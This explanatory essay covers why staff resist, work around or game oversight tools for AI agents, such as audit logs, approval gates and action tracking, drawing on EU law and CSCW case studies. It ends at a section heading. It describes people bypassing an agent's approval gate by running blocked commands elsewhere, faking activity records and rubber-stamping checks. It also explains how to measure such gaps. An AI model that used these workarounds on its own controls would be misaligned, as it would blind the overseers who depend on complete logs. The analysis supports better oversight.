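# Why people inside organizations resist or game oversight tools for AI, and which tools they use

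## Audit logs, approval gates and action tracking, and how people avoid them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and uses other software along the way, for example to search a database, edit a file or send an email. Organizations that use agents install tools so that somebody can see what the agents did, stop them, and answer for the result. The people who should use these tools often don't, or use them in a way that leaves little of value in the record. Office workers treated shared calendars and project trackers in much the same way in the 1980s. Some of the best explanations for this behaviour come from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a research field that took shape in that decade and studies how groups use, adapt and reject shared software.

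### The tools

An audit log is a stored record of what a system or person did, when, and on whose authority. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) describe what the log should contain for a coding agent, which writes and changes software. Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. In their example, somebody asks an agent to limit how fast orders can reach a web service. The session log keeps the prompt, the agent's intermediate reasoning, every call to another tool with its arguments and result, and the time of each event. The logging software then signs a further record that links the logs to the finished change and names the owner accountable for it and any reviewers. The format requires an owner but not a reviewer, and in the example the owner is also the only reviewer. A valid signature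 shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but Kainan and Hershman point out that it does not show that the record is complete or its contents true.

An approval gate is a point at which work stops until a named person or an automated check allows it to continue. An everyday example is the prompt a developer sees before a coding agent runs a command, such as one that deletes a folder or installs a package from the internet. The developer can allow or refuse the command. Many software teams also have a gate later in the work, called a protected branch. This is a setting on the shared copy of their code that blocks any new change until a colleague has reviewed it or a required test has passed. The people who set up an agent decide how many gates it meets. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for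 every action to agents that need none. If somebody gets round a gate, the finished code may not show it, which is one reason Kainan and Hershman want the log and the gate to work together.

Action tracking continuously records the steps people or AI systems take, usually for managers to see. For example, an AI customer-service agent might look up orders, issue refunds, open tickets and pass hard cases to human staff. A dashboard can show a manager each step as it happens, with hourly totals for the agent next to those for the staff. The staff may not think of the dashboard as a tool for overseeing AI.

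Audit logs, approval gates and action tracking overlap. A workflow system, which is software that orders or records the steps of a job as it passes between people, can provide all three from one set of data. They differ in who looks at the data and when. An investigator opens a log after something has gone wrong, whereas an approver has to decide before anything has happened, often with less information.

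### What European law requires

Some organizations will soon have to install such tools. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and three of its articles directly concern logs and human oversight.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically over their whole lifetime, so that people can spot risky situations and follow how the system runs. For most systems the article leaves the exact contents of the log open. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. There the log must hold the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

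The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

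The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

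As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. Many high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays with technical standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

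The duties also cover only some agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act has no legal category for agents, and that whether an agent is high-risk depends on its task. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but the paper's table of common agents lists no high-risk trigger for a coding agent. A company that logs its coding agents will therefore usually have a reason other than these articles.

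### Four ways of avoiding them

The simplest way to avoid these tools is to refuse them openly. In *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, Jonathan Grudin, a computer scientist who studied why software for groups so often failed, describes a management group that considered a system for recording the issues, arguments and counter-arguments behind its decisions. The manager wanted the group to project a strong sense of consensus, so a lasting record of who had opposed what was politically unacceptable, and the group abandoned the plan. The objection came from the person in charge, who risked less by refusing than a junior employee would have.

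A workaround gets the job done without following the prescribed procedure. For example, a developer whose agent keeps stopping at an approval gate might copy the blocked command and run it by hand in another window that has no gate. The work gets done, perhaps well, but the log is missing a step. People sometimes fill the gap with an after-the-fact record, written to fit what the system accepts. Even a true record may hide the order in which things happened or the point at which somebody was unsure, both of which an investigator would want to know.

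People game a tool when they improve what it records without improving what it is meant to secure. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) describes a clear early example. When an employee reported a priority problem in a company's work management system, the system began sending the employee automatic requests for progress reports, which would go to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting priority problems. The system detected that they had stopped using it and alerted an administrator, who complained. The employees then wrote programs that periodically opened files and changed their dates. The monitor registered this as activity, but the system was of little use to anybody, and the company eventually withdrew it quietly.

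Grudin heard this story from a colleague and gives no company name or numbers, so it doesn't show how common such gaming was. The order of events is still instructive. People used the tool honestly until honesty caused them trouble, then went silent, and faked activity only after the system began counting silence as a fault.

Ritual compliance, in which people complete a required check that has no effect on any decision, is harder to see. A reviewer may allow every command without reading it, or a committee may approve every form it receives. The approvals in the log look the same whether or not the reviewer read the commands. The main difference from gaming is that nobody has to intend to deceive anyone.

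For this reason, a count of finished checks is a poor measure of oversight. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of real problems that a check stops. If a reviewer handles 200 requests, ten of which contain a serious error, and stops one of the ten, the completion rate is 100 percent but the catch rate is 10 percent. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there were to catch, but the catch rate can be estimated with a seeded test, in which somebody plants known problems among the real items and counts how many the reviewers notice. None of the three articles of the AI Act sets a catch rate or requires a seeded test.

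### Why people avoid them: five explanations

Researchers disagree about why people avoid these controls. Their explanations suggest different remedies, though more than one explanation can be true of the same office.

In the 1988 paper, Grudin examined several kinds of group software that companies had spent heavily on for little return, and found three causes of the failures. The software failed in use because it required extra work from people who saw no direct benefit from it. Companies built it anyway because the managers who chose it relied on intuition, which is a good guide to what people like themselves will want but a poor guide to what others will want. Companies then didn't learn from the failures because group software is hard to evaluate. A researcher can watch one person use a spreadsheet for an hour in a laboratory, but a group's motives and politics take days or weeks to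 observe and are hard to reproduce there.

Grudin's main example of the work-benefit gap, in which the people who do the extra work are not the ones who gain from it, was automatic meeting scheduling. The software checks everyone's electronic calendar and picks a time when all are free. The person who calls the meeting, typically a manager, benefits, but subordinates must keep electronic calendars that they would not otherwise keep. Earlier field studies had found that most of the people who kept them were managers with secretaries. Everyone else appeared to be free all day, so the software booked meetings on top of their other commitments. The same split is easy to find with audit logs, where a developer may have to explain each change an agent made so that an auditor can look it up a year later.

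Grudin thought a system could sometimes succeed despite the gap. One organization's voice-messaging system failed until top management took away the receptionists who had been taking messages, and then even early critics came to like it. Over about twenty years, programmers had come to accept documenting their code as part of the job. But an organization will make that effort only for a system it considers important, and Grudin doubted it would do so for each new application.

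M. Lynne Markus and Terry Connolly extended the argument in 1990, pointing out that what one user gains depends on what the others do. Suppose a team of ten keeps a shared log, and each entry takes three minutes to write and saves each of the other nine people one minute. If everyone writes one entry, each person spends three minutes and saves nine, for a net saving of six. Somebody who writes nothing still saves nine. Whatever the others do, each person is three minutes better off not writing. If everyone reasons this way, the log stays empty, and all ten are worse off than if all had written. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Connolly, Thorn and Heminger analyse shared databases in the same terms in *Discretionary databases as social dilemmas*. Grudin observed that this model makes the original problem worse, because the tool can fail even when everyone does the same amount of work and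 benefits equally.

Even people with good reason to keep an accurate record may be unable to, because the record may have no place for the work as they actually do it. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Lucy Suchman (1983), a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, used a case from an accounting office to argue that system designers recognize how central procedures are to office work but tend to ignore what it takes to carry them out. Later researchers who spent long periods watching people at work made similar observations. Procedures leave out missing documents, exceptions, and the colleagues who know how to handle them. Some of what procedures leave out is also awkward to state. Grudin mentions a meeting scheduler that worked by priority and failed because people disliked admitting publicly that some of their meetings mattered little. On this view, a workaround is often a sign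 of competence, and stricter enforcement of the procedure would make the work worse.

Suchman later gave a more political explanation in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), which discussed The Coordinator, an email system that required people to label their messages by intent, for example as requests or promises. Suchman argued that a scheme of categories is a means of discipline. Whoever imposes the scheme decides what counts as an action, and once staff have sorted their own conduct into it, others can use the result to hold them to account. Suchman called such systems "technologies of accountability" and took the bookkeeper's ledger of paid and unpaid debts as the model. Drawing on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, Suchman treated refusing to use an imposed category as resistance. If Suchman is right, an easier interface will not help, because employees already understand what the tool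 is for. Terry Winograd, who helped create The Coordinator, replied in *Categories, disciplines, and social coordination* (1993) that Suchman had misunderstood how such a theory works in practice.

Other researchers start from the limits of attention. Even reviewers who benefit from the tool, find that it fits their work, and have no quarrel with management will miss things. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust the machine's output too much and check it too little. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve too many things, and it can affect even reviewers who distrust the machine. A reliable system makes both harder to resist, because a reviewer who has allowed two hundred harmless commands has some reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. Warning reviewers about automation bias may not help much, since they can understand it and still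 have too many items to clear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's requirement that providers enable awareness of the bias, and finds that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes.

The last explanation concerns the organization more than the individual. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal policies because regulators, funders and the public expect them to. Following these policies closely would often get in the way of the work, so organizations keep formal policy separate from what their members do, avoid close inspection, and rely on good faith. This lasting separation is called decoupling. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related development in *The Audit Society* (1997). As auditing spread through British public life, auditors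 increasingly examined an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organizations responded by making themselves easy to audit, and Power doubted that the reassurance this produced was based on much knowledge of how well they performed.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, the organization has a rule and does not follow it. A company might announce that a person reviews every change a coding agent makes, while its developers merge the changes unread. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule, but the rule does little to serve its purpose. The company's reviewers might read every line and record their approval, while the serious risk lies in the agent's passwords and access rights, which no reviewer sees. An inspector who compared the company's policy with its practice would find only the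 first problem.

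## The Coordinator: email that made people label their commitments

By 1987 a Californian company called Action Technologies was selling The Coordinator, the email program whose labels Suchman later criticized. The program used the labels to record who asked for a piece of work, who agreed to do it and by when, and who accepted the result. It had nothing to do with AI, but organizations now want a similar record from approval gates and action tracking. Studies of how people used the program bear on part of Suchman's dispute with Winograd.

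### How the program worked

The design came from speech-act theory, which treats speaking as a form of action. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that somebody who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" is performing an act, so the words are neither true nor false. John Searle later sorted utterances into five categories by what the speaker does with them. An assertive commits the speaker to something being true, and a commissive commits the speaker to a future action. With a directive, the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. A declaration, such as the wedding formula, makes something so, and an expressive conveys a feeling, as an apology does. The Coordinator's main designers were Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile who chaired Action Technologies, and Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford. They thought offices ran mostly on directives and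 commissives, which they called requests and promises.

*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes how requests and promises fit together in a "conversation for action", a network of numbered states in which each thing someone says moves the conversation from one state to another. Suppose Ana needs a financial report from Ben for a meeting on Thursday. In The Coordinator, she chooses "Request" from a menu, names Ben as the recipient, and writes what she wants in her own words. The program doesn't interpret the text, so it relies on Ana to label it correctly. It then prompts her for three optional dates: when Ben should reply, when the work should be finished, and when to issue an alert. Ana asks for a reply by Monday evening so she can look elsewhere if he says no.

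Ana's request moves the conversation from State 1 to State 2, and it is Ben's turn. His menu lets him promise, decline or make a counter-offer, such as a shorter report. He can also delay his answer with a "commit-to-commit", a promise to say by a certain date whether he can do it. When Ben chooses "Promise", the program writes "I promise to do as you request" for him, the conversation enters State 3, and "Decline" disappears from his menu. On Wednesday he reports that the work is complete, which leads to State 4. Ana finds a page of figures missing and rejects his report of completion, so the conversation returns to State 3. Ben adds the page and reports completion again. Ana declares that she is satisfied, and the conversation closes in State 5.

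The conversation could also have closed without a report if Ben had declined at the start or cancelled his promise later, or if Ana had withdrawn the request. The program treats all of these outcomes as complete because neither person is waiting for the other. While the conversation is open, either of them can list the promises they have made, the replies they are waiting for, and everything due on a given day.

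The program records only what people say about the work. Winograd places the work itself outside the conversation structure. State 5 means that Ana said she was satisfied, but the figures could still be wrong. Winograd also points out that people in offices normally leave many of these steps unsaid. Ana might see the report on her desk and say nothing, and Ben would take her silence as acceptance. In The Coordinator, somebody has to select the menu item, or the conversation stays on the list of unfinished business.

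### What its designers reported

In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) gave a favourable account of the program in use. They wrote that people did not experience labelling as extra work, because choosing from a menu replaced some of the typing. Many replies needed only the standard text, and experienced users almost always filled in at least one of the dates. They also believed that deciding whether a message was a request made people ask what they were trying to achieve, and that this habit carried over to conversations away from the computer. In an earlier book, Winograd and Flores said that people managing large software projects reported much better productivity.

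An experiment at another company gives the educational claim a little support. *Computer Support for Cooperative Work* (De Michelis, 1990), a guide for clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, describes a 1985 experiment at Digital Equipment Corporation with a similar program called Contract. An engineering team there discovered that its members had been largely unaware that most of their conversations involved some kind of commitment. This finding doesn't show that they worked better once they noticed. The designers' own account of The Coordinator doesn't give the number of users or compare the program with ordinary email, and Flores's company was selling it.

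Flores and colleagues acknowledged that the labels could sound unfriendly, especially to new users, who were sometimes frustrated by what they saw as regimentation. In their account, the program did best where people were fairly confident of their position and knew which requests they could turn down without suffering for it. Where roles were unsettled, people might need to "suggest" something and see how others reacted, which is hard to do when every message has a label. Flores and colleagues also mentioned that critics called such programs "missionary software", and replied that people would probably reject, ignore or subvert any system that outsiders forced on them.

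### What users did

In 1988, Carasik and Grantham published the results of a trial of The Coordinator at Pacific Bell, a telephone company. The users had different jobs and worked in different places, some with different computer equipment. The researchers wanted to test both the program as a communication tool and the theory behind it, but managed only the first. They looked for changes in users' thinking with semantic differential scales, on which a person marks a point between two opposite words, such as "good" and "bad". The scales gave evidence of only one change, which was for the worse. Users' informal comments were far more negative, and the researchers concluded that they should also have measured how group members felt about one another and the work. The group was not convinced that the program offered enough to justify the effort of learning it.

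In the trial De Michelis describes, 15 users attended a four-hour course, and the person supporting them then had to spend at least two more hours training each one. That comes to at least six hours per person, or 90 hours for the group, not counting the trainer's time. This is a lot of training for a new way of sending email and, at least for beginners, it is hard to reconcile with the designers' view that labelling took no extra effort.

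De Michelis instead attributed the bad reaction mainly to a need for more education, which satisfied users elsewhere had also mentioned. Training would help if people disliked the labels because they did not understand them, but not if they understood the labels and saw little use for them. It would also add to an effort that they already thought too great. Carasik and Grantham also asked for better support, along with a better interface and more flexible terms. The trial covered only 15 people using the first version of the program, so it doesn't show how later versions did in other companies.

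De Michelis also describes a setting that suited the program better. A British financial services firm, GRE Personal Financial Management Services, had installed it at 25 sites in the UK and one in Germany, partly so that branch managers could follow their commission claims. A manager could ask head office for a commission cheque, demand an answer by the next day, and learn automatically if head office needed more information. The system logged any unexplained delay. The managers who filled in the requests also wanted the cheques, so the work-benefit gap was small for them. Head office had less to gain from a log of its own delays. De Michelis gives no figures on whether cheques arrived sooner.

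Christine Bullen and John Bennett studied groupware, or software that supports groups, at several companies for *Groupware in practice: An interpretation of work experience* (1990). Their evidence came from people doing their ordinary jobs, not from a short trial. Suchman cites their research and a 1986 field experiment by Bonnie Johnson and colleagues as evidence that people used some of The Coordinator's features and ignored others as it suited them.

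As Suchman recognized, this pattern could mean that users failed to follow a good method, or that the program survived because they could adapt it to their own purposes. Either way, the record is hard to rely on. If half the staff send their requests as free-form notes, a list of open promises will look complete but leave out much of what people have agreed to do.

### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

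Suchman argued in 1993 that imposed categories discipline the people who have to use them. Her criticism depends on how labelling affects ordinary talk. Researchers who analyse recorded conversations had found that a speaker's intention can take shape during the conversation, partly through how the other person responds. A computer can't infer such intentions from a message's text, so The Coordinator had people label their own messages. The labels stayed in a record that colleagues could bring up later when calling one another to account.

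By ordinary email, Ben might have answered "I'll see what I can do", which leaves both him and Ana some room to interpret what he agreed to. In The Coordinator he can promise, decline, or send a free-form note that is plainly neither. If he promises and misses the date, the missed promise appears on Ana's list, and there is little point in arguing about what he meant. Flores and colleagues had acknowledged that a sender can no longer be ambiguous about whether a message is a request, and that a free-form message takes on a meaning of its own because the sender could have chosen "Request". They thought the gain in clarity was worth it.

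Suchman also pointed to their remark that the program worked best where authority was clear and stable. If so, Suchman argued, it reproduced an existing order more than it helped people work out a new one. If Ana is Ben's manager, it is harder for him to choose "Decline" than it would be for her, even though the menus look even-handed because each can see their own unanswered requests.

In 1987, Winograd discussed a study by Jens Kaasbøll of a Norwegian children's ward where nurses kept a card file on each patient. Kaasbøll noted that the nurses had a reason not to write mistakes down, because patients could sue over a mistake and the hospital could punish it. Winograd concluded that explicit records never correspond to an objective reality, because people make them for their own purposes.

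*Categories, disciplines, and social coordination*, Winograd's reply to Suchman, took up the comparison with a bookkeeper's ledger and defended the ledger. Winograd's grandfather started a small business early in the twentieth century and ran it from his pocket, putting in what customers paid and taking out what he needed for supplies. That worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew he had to know how much had come in and for what, and the tax authorities wanted records. A company with 10,000 employees around the world has the same problem keeping track of promises. People who meet every day can sort out what somebody meant, but people who never meet need shared categories, just as two firms need compatible accounts to settle a bill. Winograd thought a large organization could not do without a standard structure, so the question for him was how to impose one appropriately.

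The comparison with bookkeeping works well for records that outsiders must be able to read, such as audit logs. It is weaker for The Coordinator because an accountant can check a ledger against a bank statement or the stock on the shelves, while there is often no way to check whether a message was really a promise or whether its conditions were met. Firms also usually pay a bookkeeper to keep their books, whereas The Coordinator's users were all expected to label their own messages in the middle of other work.

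Winograd agreed with Suchman that the people whose work a scheme represents must take part in designing it, that nobody should assume a scheme captures everything that matters to them, and that explicit commitments suit some settings better than others. He knew the last point from experience. The program and its successors had done much better at managing engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than at organizing researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. The engineers already had forms and procedures, so the program replaced something clumsy, while the researchers had managed with ordinary email and were more likely to feel that somebody had imposed a structure on them. This is a designer's rule of thumb, and Winograd gave no numbers to support it, but it fits the complaints at Pacific Bell.

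### The commentaries, and what user studies could settle

The journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* (1994) printed twelve commentaries on the exchange, and Suchman answered them in *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995). Philip Agre, who had studied how computers come to track what people do, called in his commentary, *Accountability and discipline* (1994), for an analysis of the institutions and social orders around such systems. The commentary cites another of his articles from that year, *Surveillance and Capture*, which helps explain what is unusual about The Coordinator. In that article, surveillance means watching people from outside, often secretly, while they carry on as before. Capture means breaking an activity into a fixed set of named actions and having people carry it out in those terms, so that a computer can follow it. Ben produces the record himself each time he picks from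 the menu, so nobody needs to spy on him. A rule about who may read the record would therefore answer only part of Suchman's objection, because somebody has still decided which actions Ben can choose from.

Michael Lynch separated two claims that the designers had combined. The first is that The Coordinator merely reveals a structure already present in office talk. The second is that it supplies a standard to which people can be held. Studies of users provide little evidence about the first claim, which is better examined by people who study conversation, and Carasik and Grantham were unable to evaluate the theory in their trial. Winograd's defence doesn't need the first claim to be wholly true, because he judged this kind of theory by whether people could build something useful with it.

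The second claim can be tested. Wanda Orlikowski wrote that whom a category system enables or constrains "can only be assessed empirically", by looking at the categories, the setting and the people involved. Richard Harper complained that Suchman had missed the chance to study The Coordinator in use. Suchman accepted that her critique rested on the designers' texts, and defended reading them closely as worthwhile in itself. A direct test would check whether managers used the records to bring up missed dates in appraisals, and whether junior staff declined fewer requests than senior staff or handled awkward ones by telephone. Low use would not answer these questions, since people also stop using software because it is tedious, as the Pacific Bell group may have done.

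Dave Randall doubted that categories have any political force of their own. He asked whether it was the new names or the missionaries' ban on native names that cut later generations off from their past. Suchman answered "Both." Field studies could also help answer this question by comparing offices where the same labels were optional with offices where management required them.

Bill Curtis and Suchman disagreed about how to define success. Curtis expected people to judge coordination software mainly by performance, not politics, although he added that explicit records would not fix an organization that lacked integrity in how it made commitments. Suchman replied that measuring performance requires an objective, and that choosing one is political. If a study found that staff answered requests twice as fast with The Coordinator but stayed an hour later to do it, managers and staff could accept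 both findings and still disagree about whether the program had worked.

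## A print shop that filled in its tracking system after the work was done

Suchman had criticized The Coordinator from its designers' texts, without watching anybody use it. In *Workflow From Within and Without*, Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) studied a different system in use on the shop floor of a British printing company, where staff had to log every job they did. The researchers found that different groups coped with the same software in quite different ways.

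The researchers call the company Establishment Printers. It employed more than 2,000 people and had recently won contracts to run print rooms for UK government organizations. At one of these, which they call the Department, it had three sites, two in the north of England and one in London. The Department's invitation to tender required a management information system that would capture data from the shop floor in real time. A legally binding contract then required use of the system and monthly audit meetings, where the system's reports had to show that the company was delivering the service it had promised.

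The company chose software that the researchers call PRINTFLOW PF2. Office staff registered each job on a computer, with its customer, cost code, deadline and the series of processes it would go through, such as copying and binding. The shop floor had keypad stations with keys for the names of workers, machines, processes and materials. An operator starting a process identified herself and typed in the job number. When the process was finished, she identified herself again and entered the materials used and any waste. The company expected the system to produce invoices and job reports. It also hoped for up-to-date stock figures, a live view of all three sites, and perhaps a replacement for clocking on and off.

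### How the printers kept work moving

Orders often arrived with little or no warning. The sites offered a same-day counter service for small jobs and a ten-day turnaround for work that had to go through the shop floor. Bowers and colleagues found that everyone tried to maintain a "smooth flow", in which nobody was overloaded while a colleague sat idle and no job tied up the shop floor while others waited.

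Office staff put each job in a see-through jacket with a copy of the order, called a docket, and placed it in an operator's in-tray by delivery date. Operators then rearranged the jobs. On a digital machine, a run of several thousand white A4 copies needed only an occasional check, so a skilled operator would start that first and meanwhile scan and crop the originals for the next few jobs. Long runs were also useful at lunchtime, when one operator could start the job and another, back from a break, could finish it.

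Operators started some jobs early, which the researchers call "jumping the gun". If a monthly report always had the same cover, they could print the covers before the month's text arrived. The sites also stored some customers' documents digitally, and staff often printed the usual number of copies before anyone had confirmed the order. When customers ordered by phone, staff sometimes filled in the order form last.

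Workers also shared tasks. Operators could see one another across the room and hear when a machine needed attention. A change in pitch might mean the paper was about to run out, and someone nearby could refill the tray if the machine's operator was elsewhere. At one northern site, a window separated the shop floor from the counter, where a worker called Mary had quiet periods between customers. An operator with too much to do could catch Mary's eye, get a nod, and pass a job over.

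### Four clashes with PF2

PF2 caused trouble because staff had to describe their work in its terms, which left out much of what they did. It was not an approval gate, since it did not control the printing machines.

PF2 could record nothing about a job that had no job number, so an operator who started a job before it had a number could not log the work. Staff could note the details on paper and enter them later, but until then the live view of the shop floor would be wrong. If they entered nothing, the company would be billing the Department for work that, according to the record, nobody had done. The counter had a similar problem, because somebody had to register each small copying job before doing it. The sites could have registered all the counter work as one continuous job, but then they could not have billed each customer separately.

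The system also let each operator log only one process at a time. Once an operator had logged the start of a long print run, PF2 would not accept any scanning they did while it printed. The operator could stop scanning and lose the time, or keep scanning and leave it out of the record. Leaving it out was also a problem, because scanning took a lot of labour and the company wanted to charge for it separately.

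Logging a job took about as long for two copies as for twenty thousand. A small job on three colours of paper needed roughly three times as many key presses as a big job on one colour. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes to enter, and an operator might do tens of jobs in a day. Customers at the counter had to wait while somebody typed.

PF2 recorded each process under one operator's name. On a big job, one person might refill the paper while another unloaded copies and a third scanned the next pages. The three had to agree on whose name to enter, and the other two might then appear idle. A colleague who took over a run at lunchtime had to log it under the name of the person who had started it, so the record didn't show that person's lunch break.

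*Disempowerment and Resistance in the Print Industry?* (Button, Mason and Sharrock, 2003) describes what is evidently the same system under another invented name, SURVALANT. It adds that individual entries made people wary of helping one another. Operators had to answer for wasted paper, jams or crooked pages logged under their own numbers, so letting a colleague use that number became risky, and they grew more hesitant about passing work to Mary.

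Bowers and colleagues describe a conflict between workflow "from within" and workflow "from without". Workflow from within is the order that workers create as they work. With each docket, an operator decides whether the job is the right one for them, whether to do it next, and who should have it afterwards. Workflow from without comes from outside the work, in this case from PF2's model of printing as a series of separate processes, each with one operator and a start and finish time. The researchers did not think the model was simply wrong, because it followed a single job through the shop, which suits somebody checking an invoice. But the operators had to deal with many jobs at once.

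### Workarounds in London, paper in the north

The company could not drop PF2 without breaking its contract, so the London site looked for ways to make it less of a burden. A function called "gang job" let an operator group several small jobs and enter the total materials once. PF2 then divided the total equally among the jobs. If a gang contained one job of two copies and one of 200, PF2 would record 101 sheets for each, overstating the first customer's use by 99 sheets and understating the second's by 99.

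Bowers and colleagues point out that when a gang of jobs used mixed materials, PF2 could record 0.09 sheets of blue paper for a job done entirely on white. One blue sheet split evenly across eleven jobs would produce that figure. The total for the gang would still be correct and could be used for reordering paper, but the figure for each job would be wrong, and the company needed those figures to justify what it charged. Staff could therefore use the function only occasionally, such as when several very similar jobs arrived together.

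Another function, "labour charge", let operators record a second process while the first was still running. They entered the time in decimal hours (0.25 for a quarter of an hour) after the second process ended, so even in London they filled in part of the supposedly real-time record afterwards. This got the scanning into the record, but operators had to keep their own note of when they had started. Whether work appeared as a timed process or a labour charge depended only on which task had interrupted which, so the distinction meant nothing to anyone reading the record later.

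Staff in London had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months, they had cleared the in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days. This suggests that PF2 was slowing them down, but it is a single episode. The contract and the software also arrived together, so some of the overtime may have come from the new workload. The paper doesn't report how many extra hours people worked.

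The northern sites experimented with PF2's own workarounds, then stopped using the keypads. Office staff still registered jobs at the start of the day. Operators then worked as usual, writing what they had done on the dockets and putting any extra notes in the jackets. At the end of the day or the next morning, one administrator collected all the paper, including the counter orders, and typed the operators, materials and other details into PF2. The researchers don't say how long this logging took, but it didn't hold up any machines or customers.

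### Why the Department accepted the record

The northern record looked as if PF2 had captured each process as it happened, but an administrator had typed it in hours later. According to Button and colleagues, the Department did not regard the operators' paper records as objective, because the operators were describing their own work. Once the same information had been typed into the system, the resulting report looked as though a machine had compiled it, and the Department accepted it. The Department was also getting good printing and seemed satisfied that the company was keeping to its contract.

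According to Button and colleagues, the staff saw this as a realistic way of coping while their system of work was collapsing, not as "bamboozling" the Department. Local managers had helped devise it. Operators wrote down the same sort of information that PF2 required, and anyone could easily have checked it. This is a fair defence of the figures, but a weaker defence of how the company presented them. The Department wanted automatic records because it would not rely on the operators' records, yet it received those same records in a different form. Button and colleagues don't describe anyone telling the Department this.

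Button and colleagues used the case to question two accounts of electronic monitoring at work. Sewell and Wilkinson had argued in 1992 that new technology was giving management much tighter control, and Thompson and Ackroyd replied in 1995 that this underestimated how much workers resist. Neither account fits the print shop well, because operators, office staff and local managers all worked around the system together. Managers on the shop floor already knew how productive each operator was, and the operators had little to hide. Button and colleagues concluded that operators objected to how PF2 logged their work, not to having it logged. Operators kept recording their work on the dockets, which supports this conclusion. The mistrust over identity numbers fits less well, because it suggests that people also cared about who would be blamed.

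Brown, in *Representing time*, found a similar tolerance for approximate records at a British oil company. The company shared oil fields with other firms, and they used timesheets to divide the cost of staff time. When employees weren't sure which project to charge, they sometimes split the hours equally. One employee who often worked weekends never recorded them, and "juggled" the other figures to show eight hours a day. The accountants checked that the average came to about seven or eight hours, but tidy figures could pass this check whether or not they were true. Brown thought the timesheets were accurate enough for dividing the costs, though not as literal accounts of anybody's day. When the company moved the timesheets onto computers, the figures seemed to have no author, which made them look more objective.

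PF2's northern record was similarly limited. It could support an invoice or explain a charge at the monthly meeting, though anyone investigating a disputed print job would have done better to ask for the dockets. Because the details reached PF2 only when the work was over, managers could not use it to see which operator was free, how much paper was left that afternoon or whether another site was overloaded. They also could not use it to catch a job that was going wrong. An AI review form that a team fills in after launching a product has the same weakness.

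Bowers and colleagues applied Suchman's term "technologies of accountability" to PF2, and added that such systems can also make one organization answerable to another. The Department was buying the ability to inspect the printing through records, as well as the printing itself. This helps explain why PF2 survived even though it got in the printers' way. In *Process Descriptions as Organisational Accounting Devices*, Dourish (2001) suggested more generally that the success of workflow systems may have little to do with how people get their everyday work done.

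### When such a system might be reasonable

Button and colleagues thought PF2 was poorly designed for the operators' purposes. The operators were enthusiastic about their new digital printing machines, so they were not hostile to technology in general. In *'Colour, it's just a constant problem'*, a later study of colour printing, Martin, O'Neill and colleagues warn that it is not enough to complain that a system fits existing practice badly, since organizations buy such systems to change how people work. That is a reasonable warning, but the company wanted PF2 mainly to produce reports for its customer, and neither study of the company gives any sign that following PF2's model would have got the printing done sooner.

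Bowers and colleagues recognized that an organization may have good reasons to want a more detailed account of work. They thought a system like PF2 might be reasonable if the company expected the extra work and included its cost in the bid. An operator who logs 20 jobs a day at three minutes each, for example, spends an hour a day on logging. In a competitive tender, a bidder who leaves out that hour will look cheaper than one who includes it.

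Bowers and colleagues also set conditions for the customer. It should not ask for records that could end up causing it problems, as happened when logging slowed down the Department's counter service. Bidders should not make equally unrealistic promises, and both sides should understand how workers already organize their work and how an outside system can disrupt it. In their view, making a system acceptable to an organization meant keeping the list of such provisos "tolerably short".

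## Lotus Notes at two firms: one shared database ignored, one used every day

The northern print shops filled in PF2 after finishing the work because logging during it got in the way. Until 1992, technical support staff at an American software company also logged their work late. They took notes on paper and later typed some of their calls into a database, but one manager estimated that about half were never entered. The company then replaced the database with one built in Lotus Notes, and within two years the staff were recording the steps they took on each customer's problem. Meanwhile, a much larger consultancy had given Notes to all its consultants, who mostly used it for email and rarely for what the firm had bought it to do. Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology and organizations at MIT, researched both firms and gave them invented names. The consultancy is Alpha in *Learning from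 Notes* (1992), and the software company is Zeta in *Evolving with Notes* (1995).

Notes combined email with shared databases that people in different offices could read, search and add to. Firms could also build their own applications in it. Alpha installed Notes for everyone and expected them to find uses for it, whereas Zeta built one application for one job.

### Alpha: nothing to charge the time to

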